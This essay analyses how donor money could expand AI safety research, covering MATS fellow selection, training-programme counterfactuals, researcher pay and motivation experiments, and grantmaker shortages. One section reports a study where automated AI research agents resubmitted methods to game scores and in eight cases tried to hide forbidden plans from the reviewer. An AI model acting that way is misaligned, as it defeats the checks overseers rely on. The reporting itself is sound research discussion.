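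These ratings don't refute Habryka, however. The data start in 2024, and his comparison was partly with people who came in 2022 and 2023. Mentors also picked their own fellows in these cohorts, so each was grading someone chosen to suit their own taste. If MATS recruits more mentors who want good engineers, and finds them good engineers, ratings will hold steady or rise while what Habryka cares about disappears. People also tend to grade against what they are used to, so a mentor whose recent fellows have all been a bit weaker may still give the typical one a 7.

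Two of the four scores, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, do cover Habryka's concerns. But MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation in the scores. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments tends to mark that fellow up on commitment too, which psychologists call a halo effect. A steady commitment score is therefore weak evidence that fellows' commitment has not changed.

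Mentors also give their ratings too early to capture the most valuable results. Kidd himself says that these results, such as a new organisation or a research direction that others take up, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. The scale also stops at 10, so a fellow who goes on to change the field can get the same rating as a very good colleague.

Rising scores on the coding test, which Kidd had cited as a sign that fellows were improving, are poor evidence that they were. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, scores do not usefully predict how mentors will rate admitted applicants, although they predict admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70–78% of the time. MATS's analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

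The way MATS selects fellows makes the coding test look worse than it is. Applicants with poor coding scores usually get in only if they are strong in some other way, and among those admitted, these other strengths can cancel out a real advantage that coding skill gives in the wider pool. Fellows with higher coding scores also got lower marks for commitment in all three cohorts (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). This would seem to support Habryka's view, but the same selection effect applies. Selecting for coding may bring in people who care less, or poor coders may have been admitted because they cared so much.

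MATS has started asking applicants for their views on AI risk. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the summer 2026 application had them rank AI risks, and that MATS scored their rankings against a reference ordering. Applicants can learn the expected answer, and they will if Habryka is right about gaming.

### How much a bigger intake costs

Everything MATS knew from the application explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts it tested, so MATS cannot predict very well which applicants will do well. This may be the most useful finding in the analysis for a donor deciding whether to pay for more places. A programme that selects poorly loses little quality by admitting more people, just as a funder who picks grants at random loses little by making more of them.

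A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers. Suppose that applications predict a quarter of the variation in later performance, performance follows a bell curve, and MATS admits the highest-ranked applicants first. The next 120 applicants would then perform about 0.3 standard deviations worse than the first 120. Doubling the cohort would lower its average by about 0.16 standard deviations, or roughly 0.2 points on the mentors' ten-point scale, which is less than the usual variation between cohorts in the table. The true drop is probably bigger, since applications must predict more across the whole pool than among the people admitted, whose applications were all strong. Even so, the calculation suggests that average performance would fall slowly as cohorts grew.

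It also assumes that people will keep applying, as they have so far. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that completed applications rose from 878 for winter 2024–25 to 2,210 for summer 2026, with only modest changes in applicants' education.

The gentle decline describes only what each fellow produces. It leaves out the problems caused by growth itself, such as a dozen more weak papers for everyone to sort through.

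### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

Even if the next 120 fellows would be nearly as good as the last, paying for them achieves little if they would have gone into AI safety anyway. There is very little evidence on whether they would have. In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in the field audited 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Donors had put at least $70 million into such programmes. None of the 17 had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one published a full cost per outcome.

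MATS was found to be one of the more open programmes, but its evidence also doesn't establish what would have happened without it. In its alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Fewer than half of the alumni answered, and people are bad at judging what they would otherwise have done. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor pointed out that people that keen would probably have found another way into the field. In a separate survey of 123 alumni, people credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV more often than with skills. A stronger CV helps someone get a job, but this adds no one to the field if an equally good person would otherwise have filled that job.

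The auditor proposed a remedy similar to the studies of the NIH's funding cutoff. Programmes already score their applicants, so they could compare the outcomes of those who narrowly missed a place with those of applicants who narrowly got one. They would find most of these outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings.

Kidd objected that Coefficient Giving had already investigated MATS's impact in detail, though it had not published its findings. Those investigations may be excellent, but other donors can't use them. He also said that MATS exists mostly to speed up careers, so whether people would eventually have entered the field without it is not the main point. Speed can be measured too, as the time to a first job in the field. Finally, he said that MATS could not assign places by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and will only work with people they choose. That is a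 good objection to a randomised trial, which another commenter had suggested, but the auditor's design would not change how places are assigned.

Another commenter said that comparing people near the cutoff misses the strongest participants, who were never close to rejection and may account for half of a programme's impact. That is a serious flaw when judging whether a programme should exist, but the comparison is close to the right one for judging whether it should grow, because extra money would pay for people near the cutoff. Small samples are a bigger problem, since most programmes have a few dozen participants and only a study that pooled several programmes could detect anything but a large effect.

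The ML4Good programme responded quickly by publishing its own impact assessment, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

Until somebody does the comparison, donors have no good estimate of what funding one more programme place would achieve. The programmes may also be producing too many graduates. The auditor cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers.

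### Moving established scientists

A field that is short of senior people can hire them from neighbouring fields. The best evidence on what this costs comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how scientists responded when the NIH set aside money for particular topics and invited applications.

The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the size of an award made some difference to which scientists applied, but closeness to their earlier work mattered far more. In the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers wrote that getting a scientist to shift direction by one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific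 Investigation?*, gives an example of a shift this small. A researcher developing a vaccine for one virus switches to another virus, using the same laboratory animal and methods.

According to Dinerstein, the targeted grants led to 16–24% more publications but did not raise their quality, and many researchers went back to their old subjects when the money ran out. FQxI's article also describes research in which papers do worse the further their authors have moved from their previous work.

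This suggests that recruiting senior researchers into AI safety quickly would be expensive. But the published version of Myers's study found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, perhaps by enough to outweigh the extra cost of recruiting them.

There are also reasons to expect AI safety to attract researchers more easily. Somebody who already trains language models would need to change little to study why the models deceive people. Myers measured only the effect of money, and fear of a catastrophe also motivates people to switch. Of 18 experienced professionals interviewed while trying to enter the field, who had worked for 15 years on average, at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to do so. Several of the others had spent hundreds of unpaid hours on applications and courses. Recruits like these cost little to attract, though the interviews don't show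 whether higher salaries would bring in more of them. A donor who tries to attract established professors with funding alone, however, should expect to pay a lot for each and to see some of them return to their old fields.

### Hiring AI agents instead

All of these worries assume that research needs human researchers, which is becoming less true. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

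Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and scored the model on several tests. It then shared the result so the other four could build on it, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the target model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the winning method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

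For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, had written a paper on one of the faults, and had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison was unfair, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a fair one. The humans had to submit an idea without testing it, whereas the agents could try something, see the score and adjust. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it overstates how well they typically did. A more informative result is that agents that started from the humans' ideas did no better than agents left to choose their own direction.

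An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would therefore cost $960 plus the cost of the chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. A donor can buy agents' time in an afternoon, without finding mentors or funding a three-month fellowship, so the number of trained people no longer limits useful spending on research of this sort.

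This was a particular kind of research, however. Every fault had tests that a computer could score, and somebody had to build and check those tests first. The agents also tried few new ideas, and 98% of their methods for flattery were variants of one published approach. This is quick, measurable work that improves on known ideas, much like the projects that the mentor at the poster session found shallow. If agents can do it for a few dollars an hour, the case for training hundreds more people to do it looks weak. In the argument with Habryka, Kidd had already suggested that mentors might again prize strategic understanding as AI took over more of the experimental work.

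Agents can also bring back the quality problem in a worse form. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result, because the rules were clear and the scores could be checked.

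Much safety research, like an argument that a model much more capable than today's would stay under control, has no such scores. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents doing this kind of work could produce research that looks compelling but contains serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then believe their next system was safe when it wasn't, and might release it. A weak paper by a junior fellow mostly wastes the reader's time, but a donor could soon afford a thousand convincing and wrong ones, which could do real harm unless the donor also paid for people able to check them.

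## Higher salaries and who they attract

Few people can check research of that kind, so a donor who wants more of them quickly may mostly raise the pay of those who already do the work. The donor then gets less for each dollar but does no harm. High pay could do harm, though, if it also attracts people who care less about AI safety and have learned to say what funders want to hear.

### When money raises pay more than output

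Romer (2001) points out in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that a bigger budget need not mean more research. Total spending on researchers is their number multiplied by their average pay. If the number is fixed, employers with more money can only bid against each other for the same people.

How much of the money goes to higher salaries depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who earn $150,000 each, and donors double its budget from $150 million to $300 million, all of it spent on salaries.

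| Elasticity of supply | Researchers afterwards | Average pay afterwards | Cost of each extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $300,000 | No extra researchers |
| 0.5 | 1,260 | $238,000 | $577,000 |
| 1 | 1,414 | $212,000 | $362,000 |
| 2 | 1,587 | $189,000 | $255,000 |
| Unlimited | 2,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

With an elasticity of 1, each extra researcher costs donors $362,000, although the average salary is $212,000. The difference pays for raises for the 1,000 people already there.

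There is some evidence from US federal research that extra funding partly raises scientists' pay instead of buying more research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) compared federal research spending with scientists' pay and found that pay rose significantly when spending did. Because salaries make up most of the cost of research and the supply of scientists responds little to pay, estimates that treat all the extra spending as extra research may overstate its effect by 30–50%.

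Between 1980 and 1984, federal research spending grew by 11% as a share of the economy. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimate that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. At that rate, an 11% larger budget for physicists would buy only about 4.5% more of their time. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999) adds that mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same raises, which makes it more likely that defence money caused the increases.

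Goolsbee also argued that government spending displaced private research, because companies without federal money had to pay their scientists more too. But *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) later found that a 10% increase in government-financed research led to a 5–6% increase in privately funded research. Some of that increase could be higher pay, since the paper measured spending, but it also found productivity gains, which higher pay alone would not produce.

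### How elastic the supply of safety researchers is

Estimates of how strongly workers respond to pay at a single employer are much higher than Goolsbee's argument would suggest. *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?* (Lehr 2026) estimates that an American company that cut its inventors' pay by 10% would lose about 26% of them, an elasticity of about 2.6. But most of those inventors would presumably go to other companies and keep inventing. A nonprofit that raises its salaries can likewise fill its posts by hiring from another nonprofit, so if Coefficient Giving pays for raises at both, they may just swap staff.

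In AI safety as a whole, whether more funding hires more people or mainly raises salaries depends on the kind of person being hired. Federal agencies were a big part of the market for physicists, but safety donors are a small part of the market for people who can train language models, and AI companies largely set those salaries. A donor who matches them can probably hire many more machine-learning engineers without raising salaries much. Extra funding is more likely to raise the salaries of experienced mentors and research managers who already know the field, because new ones take years to train.

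One objection to Romer's argument about pay is that research also needs equipment, which money can buy quickly. Romer gave this little weight because equipment made up only 5–7% of spending on university research in the 1990s. The objection deserves more weight in AI safety, where computing is a bigger expense and AI agents can already run some experiments.

Supply also grows in the long run. Romer doubted that American universities would respond, but foreign students did. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of American citizens earning doctorates in science and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. AI safety can also recruit internationally, and its fellowships take months rather than the years needed for a doctorate. This is another reason for a funder to grow gradually.

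### "The Vultures Are Circling"

The worry about motives became prominent in April 2022, during the FTX boom. *The Vultures Are Circling*, a post by a newcomer to the Effective Altruism Forum under the name CitizenTen, described 16-year-olds receiving more than the median American salary and 21-year-olds receiving six- or seven-figure grants. CitizenTen described people online telling each other to apply because "all I had to do was pretend to care about x". Some chat groups were reportedly devoted to gaming applications, and one fellowship offered a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions.

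CitizenTen argued against making safer grants, testing applicants' loyalty to the movement's views, or giving less to young people. The post described the problem as "just a whisper" of what might come, and said that sincere applicants still far outnumbered the rest.

Several readers asked for evidence. One asked how common the behaviour was, and another said the post gave no support for its main claim. CitizenTen apologised for sounding alarmist and conceded that the behaviour was "not yet very common at all" and that the evidence was "just hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to". Another reader objected that publicising easy money could attract the people the post complained about, and CitizenTen agreed that it might.

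FTX collapsed that November, before anyone could find out whether CitizenTen was right. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a later post, recalls that the community was only starting to come to terms with what the money had changed. The worry returned when it seemed that AI companies' founders and staff might donate. *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* asks whether it is wise to announce so publicly that tens of billions of dollars may be coming. A community organiser replied that "vultures" insulted people who were rationally looking for funding, but shared the alarm about what the money would do to the movement's culture.

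This evidence is thin, and most of it is about grants rather than salaries. Someone who fakes an interest to win a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions has nothing more to do once the money arrives, but someone who does so to get a job has to do the work in front of colleagues who do care.

### Experiments on pay and motivation

To test whether better rewards attract less committed people, economists have randomly varied what job advertisements offered. Three of these experiments, all on public service jobs in poorer countries, had different results.

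In 2011 Mexico's government was hiring 350 agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied the recruitment in *Strengthening State Capabilities*. Of the 106 recruitment sites, 65 were chosen at random to offer 5,000 pesos a month (about $500), and the other 41 offered 3,750. The 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and motivation.

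The higher wage attracted better applicants. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. They also scored higher on a standard questionnaire about public service motivation, which asks how far people agree with 40 statements on subjects such as politics, compassion and self-sacrifice. Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that the extra pay attracted less honest people. The higher wage also helped to fill posts, and they estimated the elasticity of labour supply facing the government at about 2.15.

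A questionnaire is a weak test of motivation when the person filling it in wants the job. Applicants had signed an honour code, and Dal Bó and colleagues found no pattern in the answers that suggested faking. Still, some of the difference in motivation could be exaggeration if higher pay gives people more reason to exaggerate. The experiment measured who applied and who accepted, but not how well they did the job.

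*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that followed people into the job. In 2010 the government was recruiting two community health assistants for each of 167 rural communities, and the researchers varied the recruitment posters by district. Some posters urged people to "gain skills and boost your career" and mentioned promotion to nurse or doctor. Others asked "Want to serve your community?" Neither mentioned pay, so the experiment tested the effect of career prospects, which can lead to higher pay later. Once hired, everyone received the same information about careers and trained together for a year, so any later difference in performance should come from who applied.

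The career posters attracted applicants who were more able on average but cared less about helping others. But among the most able applicants, from whom the selection panels mostly chose, those who had seen the career posters cared just as much as those who had not. The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. Where they worked, 30% more women gave birth at the health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%.

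Ashraf and colleagues attribute this to what applicants give up. To adapt their argument with invented numbers, suppose a charity pays $150,000 and nobody values its mission at more than $250,000 a year. Someone who could earn $200,000 elsewhere will apply only if the mission is worth at least $50,000 a year to them. If the charity raises the salary to $250,000, that person would apply even if they didn't care about the mission at all, so the average applicant cares less.

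Raising the salary changes the most capable applicant from someone who could earn $400,000 elsewhere to someone who could earn $500,000, and both care as much as anyone does. A charity that hires the most capable applicants therefore gains talent without losing commitment, but one that picks at random from the pool gets more people who don't care.

The third experiment supports the pessimists. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting health promoters in rural Uganda to visit households, provide basic health care, and earn a little by selling goods such as soap and salt. Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, varied the advertised earnings across 315 communities while keeping the actual terms the same. BRAC's existing promoters earned very different amounts, so the recruitment leaflets could truthfully give different figures. Depending on the community, they listed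 monthly earnings of at least 7,000 shillings (about $2), up to 30,000, or up to 200,000 ($59).

The leaflets with the highest figure attracted 36% more applicants, according to the published version, *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019). But compared with the leaflets that gave the lowest figure, they made women who had volunteered in health care before 36% less likely to apply, and women who had never volunteered three times as likely. When Deserranno invited the women BRAC had hired to donate privately to a health charity, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. They carried out fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

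Some of them probably quit because they had expected far more money than they got. But when Deserranno compared women with similar levels of social motivation, the difference in quitting shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. A charity that had actually paid the higher amount would have avoided the disappointment but might still have put off the volunteers.

### Why the results differ

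In Uganda, women judged what kind of job it was by the pay, because neither BRAC nor the job had existed in their villages before and they had little other information. In a separate experiment with 6,845 women who only answered questions about the leaflet, those who saw the highest figure were 17% more likely to think that health promoters did the job for money. Deserranno argues that high pay for a familiar job with a familiar employer would not discourage committed people in this way. In Mexico, the employer was the federal government, and an extra 1,250 pesos probably did little to change anyone's view of it.

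The employers in Mexico and Zambia also had more applicants to choose from, with about six per post in Mexico and five in Zambia, compared with only two or three for BRAC in Uganda. The women in Uganda were fairly similar in education and income, so there was less talent for high pay to attract. BRAC's applicants for this part-time job differed mostly in commitment.

Hiring in AI safety resembles hiring in Mexico and Zambia in some ways. Many jobs attract hundreds of applicants, who differ greatly in ability and in their other job options. People who apply to a well-known research group can read its papers, so its salaries are unlikely to change their view of what it does. A new, unknown organisation is in a position closer to BRAC's in those villages. If its first advertisement leads with an unusually high salary, the most committed readers may take it for an ordinary technology company.

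The biggest difference between Zambia and AI safety is that good work is harder to recognize in AI safety. Zambia's panels could spot able applicants, and Ashraf and colleagues could count household visits and weigh children. A fellowship such as MATS struggles to predict who will do well, so its selection falls somewhere between choosing the ablest and choosing at random. The less an employer can tell about applicants, the more the average applicant matters, and in Zambia the average applicant did care less.

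Commitment also matters more when nobody can check the work. A health worker who doesn't care about patients may still make her visits if a supervisor counts them. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a study in Sierra Leone by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, found that financial incentives and community monitoring mattered for agricultural advisers' work, but reported "no good news" about changing recruitment. A safety researcher who suspects that a promising result is a mistake may be the only person who can find out, and whether they spend another month checking depends largely on how much they care about the answer.

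### What low pay selects for

A funder that keeps salaries low to screen out careerists also favours people who have savings or wealthy parents, and people who were already committed before anyone offered them a job. Some of the MATS fellows who could not have taken part without a stipend may have been just as committed as the others but needed money for rent.

The results from Mexico are evidence against using low pay as a test of sincerity. The sites that offered less attracted people who had earned less, scored lower on intelligence tests and reported less motivation to serve the public on a questionnaire. The best-paid applicant at those sites had earned 14,000 pesos a month, compared with more than 20,000 at the sites that offered more.

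AI safety nonprofits also compete with some of the best-paying employers. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) reports that AI companies often pay in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars, and occasionally several million. The hourly rate that Chen and colleagues allowed for a human safety researcher comes to about $300,000 a year. A nonprofit that paid 100 researchers $800,000 each would spend $80 million a year on salaries alone, more than twice what Coefficient Giving granted Redwood Research in November 2025.

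Nonprofits do not need to match the companies' salaries, because people accept less for work they value. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, which compared several job offers made to the same biologists, found that companies that let their scientists publish offered about 25% less. A 25% cut would bring $800,000 down to $600,000, still twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. People may give up more pay to help prevent a catastrophe than to be free to publish, but only some of those with the right skills are that worried about one.

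Small employers may have the least room to underpay. Lehr found that companies with many inventors could cut pay and keep most of them, but smaller ones had almost no such power, so a small company that paid less than its rivals would lose nearly everyone. A nonprofit's mission gives it some protection that an ordinary small company lacks, but less when the rival is an AI company with its own safety team, since a researcher can move there and keep working on the same problem.

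People can earn high salaries and still care about the risks of AI. Transformer found that Anthropic's employees had made 302 donations to American political campaigns by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000 in total. They appeared to favour candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI. However, these donors are not a random sample of well-paid people, and their employer has its own views on regulation.

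### When higher pay raises quality

Higher pay is most likely to improve the quality of hires where skill is easy to test and the best candidates have much better-paid offers elsewhere. Security engineers who check whether thieves could steal an AI model are a good example. An employer can give applicants a realistic test and hire whoever does best, but a low salary would mostly deter the people who would have passed.

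Higher pay is most likely to lower the quality of applicants in the situation CitizenTen described. A student with no well-paid alternative gives up little by applying for a large grant, so the funder can learn little from the application about how much the student cares. If the funder then asks for nothing in return, it will not find out later either. Smaller payments with a review before each renewal would be a small burden on a sincere student and make pretending less worthwhile.

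Most research jobs are somewhere in between, partly because the market does not pay for everything that AI safety needs. AI companies compete for people who can train and test models, but they may offer much less for good judgement about which dangers matter, the quality that Habryka thinks newcomers increasingly lack. Somebody with excellent judgement and average engineering skill may have no better offer. Raising salaries would then attract more applicants for that person's job without making the best candidate any easier to recognise.

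The reassuring result from Zambia also depends on capable people giving something up to take the job. If a nonprofit paid as much as the AI companies, an engineer could join it without sacrifice, and even the most capable applicants might not care about its mission. A salary well above what a researcher needs to live on, but clearly below what the companies offer, would make the job possible for people without savings while still requiring the most capable applicants to accept less than they could earn elsewhere.

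## Too few people to judge the grants

Salaries can only partly sort applicants, so before a project gets any money, somebody has to find out whether the people behind it are capable and sincere, and whether the work is worth doing. A few dozen grantmakers do this for AI safety. If donations grow much faster than the number of grantmakers, they will either leave the extra money unspent or grant it on weaker evidence.

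### From proposal to renewal

According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's AI teams fund proposals that people send in, renewals for existing grantees, and new organisations that the grantmakers came up with themselves.

Proposals often come in response to a public call. When Open Philanthropy wanted better ways to measure what AI systems can do, it asked for a short expression of interest and expected to give each project between $200,000 and $5 million over six months to two years. A single call might bring in 500 projects, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from August 2026. (80,000 Hours gives careers advice, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

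With so many proposals to review, it helps to say no quickly. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looked for the information that would rule a proposal out fastest. If a proposal passes this stage, the grantmaker questions the applicants, then talks to their former colleagues and to neutral experts, because applicants have an incentive to overstate the merits of their own work. Formal cost-effectiveness estimates are less common than in other kinds of charity, and grantmakers rely more on experience, the results of similar grants and their colleagues' opinions.

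Much of the difficulty is in judging people. 80,000 Hours describes an applicant, based on a blend of several real cases, whose last project failed because they screamed at their staff. The applicant has since taken anger management training and seems to get on with a new team. A grantmaker has to decide how much that history should count, and how to monitor the project if the grant goes ahead.

The grantmaker then writes up the case for senior colleagues or a donor, who usually know less about the subject, and settles the terms. The grant may cover only part of the plan, or provide more money if the team reaches a milestone. Afterwards the grantmaker and the team might talk as rarely as once a year or as often as every other week. Some renewals take very little time, while others take longer because the grantmaker is also helping the team hire or plan an expansion.

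Starting a new organisation takes the most staff time per dollar. Staff have to work out what the field is missing, describe a group that could supply it, persuade a founder to leave another job and help with the first months. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient Giving, did a smaller version of this when he suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, run a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and his encouragement and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

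### Thirty to sixty people

A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide were judging AI safety grants full-time, or perhaps 70 to 90 including programme heads and advisers. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If 30 to 60 people had to direct $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17–33 million. Good Ventures alone expected to give about $1 billion to AI in 2026.

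Muehlhauser wrote in a job advertisement that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. 80,000 Hours cautions that a junior grantmaker at another funder would probably move less.

As a rough calculation, suppose a grantmaker works 1,800 hours a year, spends two-thirds of them on grants, makes grants of $1 million each, and turns down four proposals for every one funded. Granting $30 million a year would leave eight hours per proposal, and granting $100 million would leave less than two and a half. The grantmaker could make fewer, larger grants instead, but each mistake would then cost more.

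### Alexander's question

The blogger Scott Alexander told Muehlhauser that five organisations could each use another $10 million. They included MATS and METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Alexander was puzzled that such well-known groups could be short of money while Coefficient Giving had millions it could not spend for lack of staff.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people such as Alexander part-time, has them look into applicants for a month or two, and directs millions of dollars based on the common-sense view that a group seems good and needs money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop.

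Muehlhauser gave a fourth reason why a good group might still have a gap in its budget, besides the wish for other donors, the funding bar and the queue for a grantmaker's time. The group might have found new uses for money since its last grant, and the staff could not recheck every grantee every few months. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

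Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving also funded many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees, and that in some cases he knew discouraging things that might have changed that fund's decision. New hires on his team would spend most of their time on planning and on starting organisations, which takes far longer than answering applications.

This resolves Muehlhauser's dilemma, because quick grants to familiar groups and slow work on new ones can both be worth doing. It explains the five groups' budgets less convincingly. A funder already knows the groups that are in the queue or have grown since their last grant, so a modest increase for them should need little investigation. A funder with unspent money could let any grantee in good standing ask for, say, 25% more without a fresh review. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving could at least tell the other fund which of the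 four reasons applied to which group.

### Twenty-eight workers per grantmaker

Another commenter doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. If about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and about 50 are grantmakers, there are 28 workers per grantmaker. With about ten people in a typical organisation, each grantmaker would cover roughly three organisations. And many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and never need a grant.

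A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with the number of people who could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them. The commenter objected that this group might include nearly everyone. Judging 1,000 applicants does take time, even if only 50 of them end up in the field. But the grantmaker's comparison makes the shortage hard to disprove, because any number of grantmakers is too few for an unlimited supply of possible projects.

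The better test is whether grantmakers can create good organisations that would not otherwise exist. If they can, each additional grantmaker increases the amount of money the field can absorb. If they mostly can't, a funder with plenty of money and few strong applicants might do better if some of its grantmakers did research or ran organisations instead. One commenter made this argument and said they had seen no evidence that would settle it. Some successes are public, but funders choose which ones to publicise, and they say many of the best are too sensitive to discuss.

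The shortage is also partly the funder's choice. Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for these jobs because it had too few applications, then told rejected applicants that it had received more than 1,500. Muehlhauser said that the team often ends a hiring round with posts unfilled because it won't lower its hiring bar and managers have little time to supervise. Readers asked why it didn't hire the runner-up, or more managers. A weak grantmaker can do more damage than a weak researcher, whose work somebody can check before publication. Still, if leaving a post empty delays $30 million in grants by a year, the runner-up would have to be quite bad for hiring them to be the worse option.

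### What haste costs

A funder that can't hire more reviewers can spend less time on each proposal. As an invented example, suppose it receives 1,000 proposals, of which 200 are good. Careful review passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, while hasty review passes 70% and 25%. Careful review also takes four times as long, so staff who could hastily review all 1,000 proposals could carefully review only 250.

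| Kind of review | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Share of grants that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, all 1,000 proposals | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Hasty, all 1,000 proposals | 140 | 200 | 41% |
| Careful, only 250 proposals | 40 | 20 | 67% |

When reviewers rush, they lose only 20 of the 160 good projects but fund 120 more bad ones, because there are four times as many bad proposals as good ones to misjudge.

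A funder that is short of staff, though, has to choose between the second row and the third. With hasty review, it funds 100 more good projects and 180 more bad ones. That is worthwhile if the bad projects only waste money and money is plentiful. But if the average bad project does more than about 0.56 times as much harm as a good project does good, the extra grants do net harm, even before counting their cost. So a low share of good grants does not by itself show that a funder should slow down.

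Bad grants can do harm. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. Critics say the 2017 grant to OpenAI did harm too. But delay also does harm. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving described a grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. She thought their new organisation would probably not have happened if the decision had been slower.

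News that a field has money can also lower the average quality of proposals. If another 1,000 proposals arrive, all of them bad, the share of grants that are good falls to 47% with careful review and 24% with hasty review, even though the reviewers judge as well as before. CitizenTen's worry about people who pretend to care is partly about this.

### How well experts can judge research

The example assumes that extra care makes reviewers more accurate. Medical research offers the most evidence on whether it does. Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015) compared reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the research those grants produced. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse produced, on average, 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The scores predicted success even among applicants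 with similar publication records, funding histories and institutions, so the reviewers were not just rewarding famous names.

Reviewers seem much worse at choosing among strong proposals. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and found that, among applications that had scored in the best 20%, the scores poorly predicted which would be most productive.

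In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer together than their scores for two different applications. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers might have agreed more about a set that included terrible ones.

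In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals and asked ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

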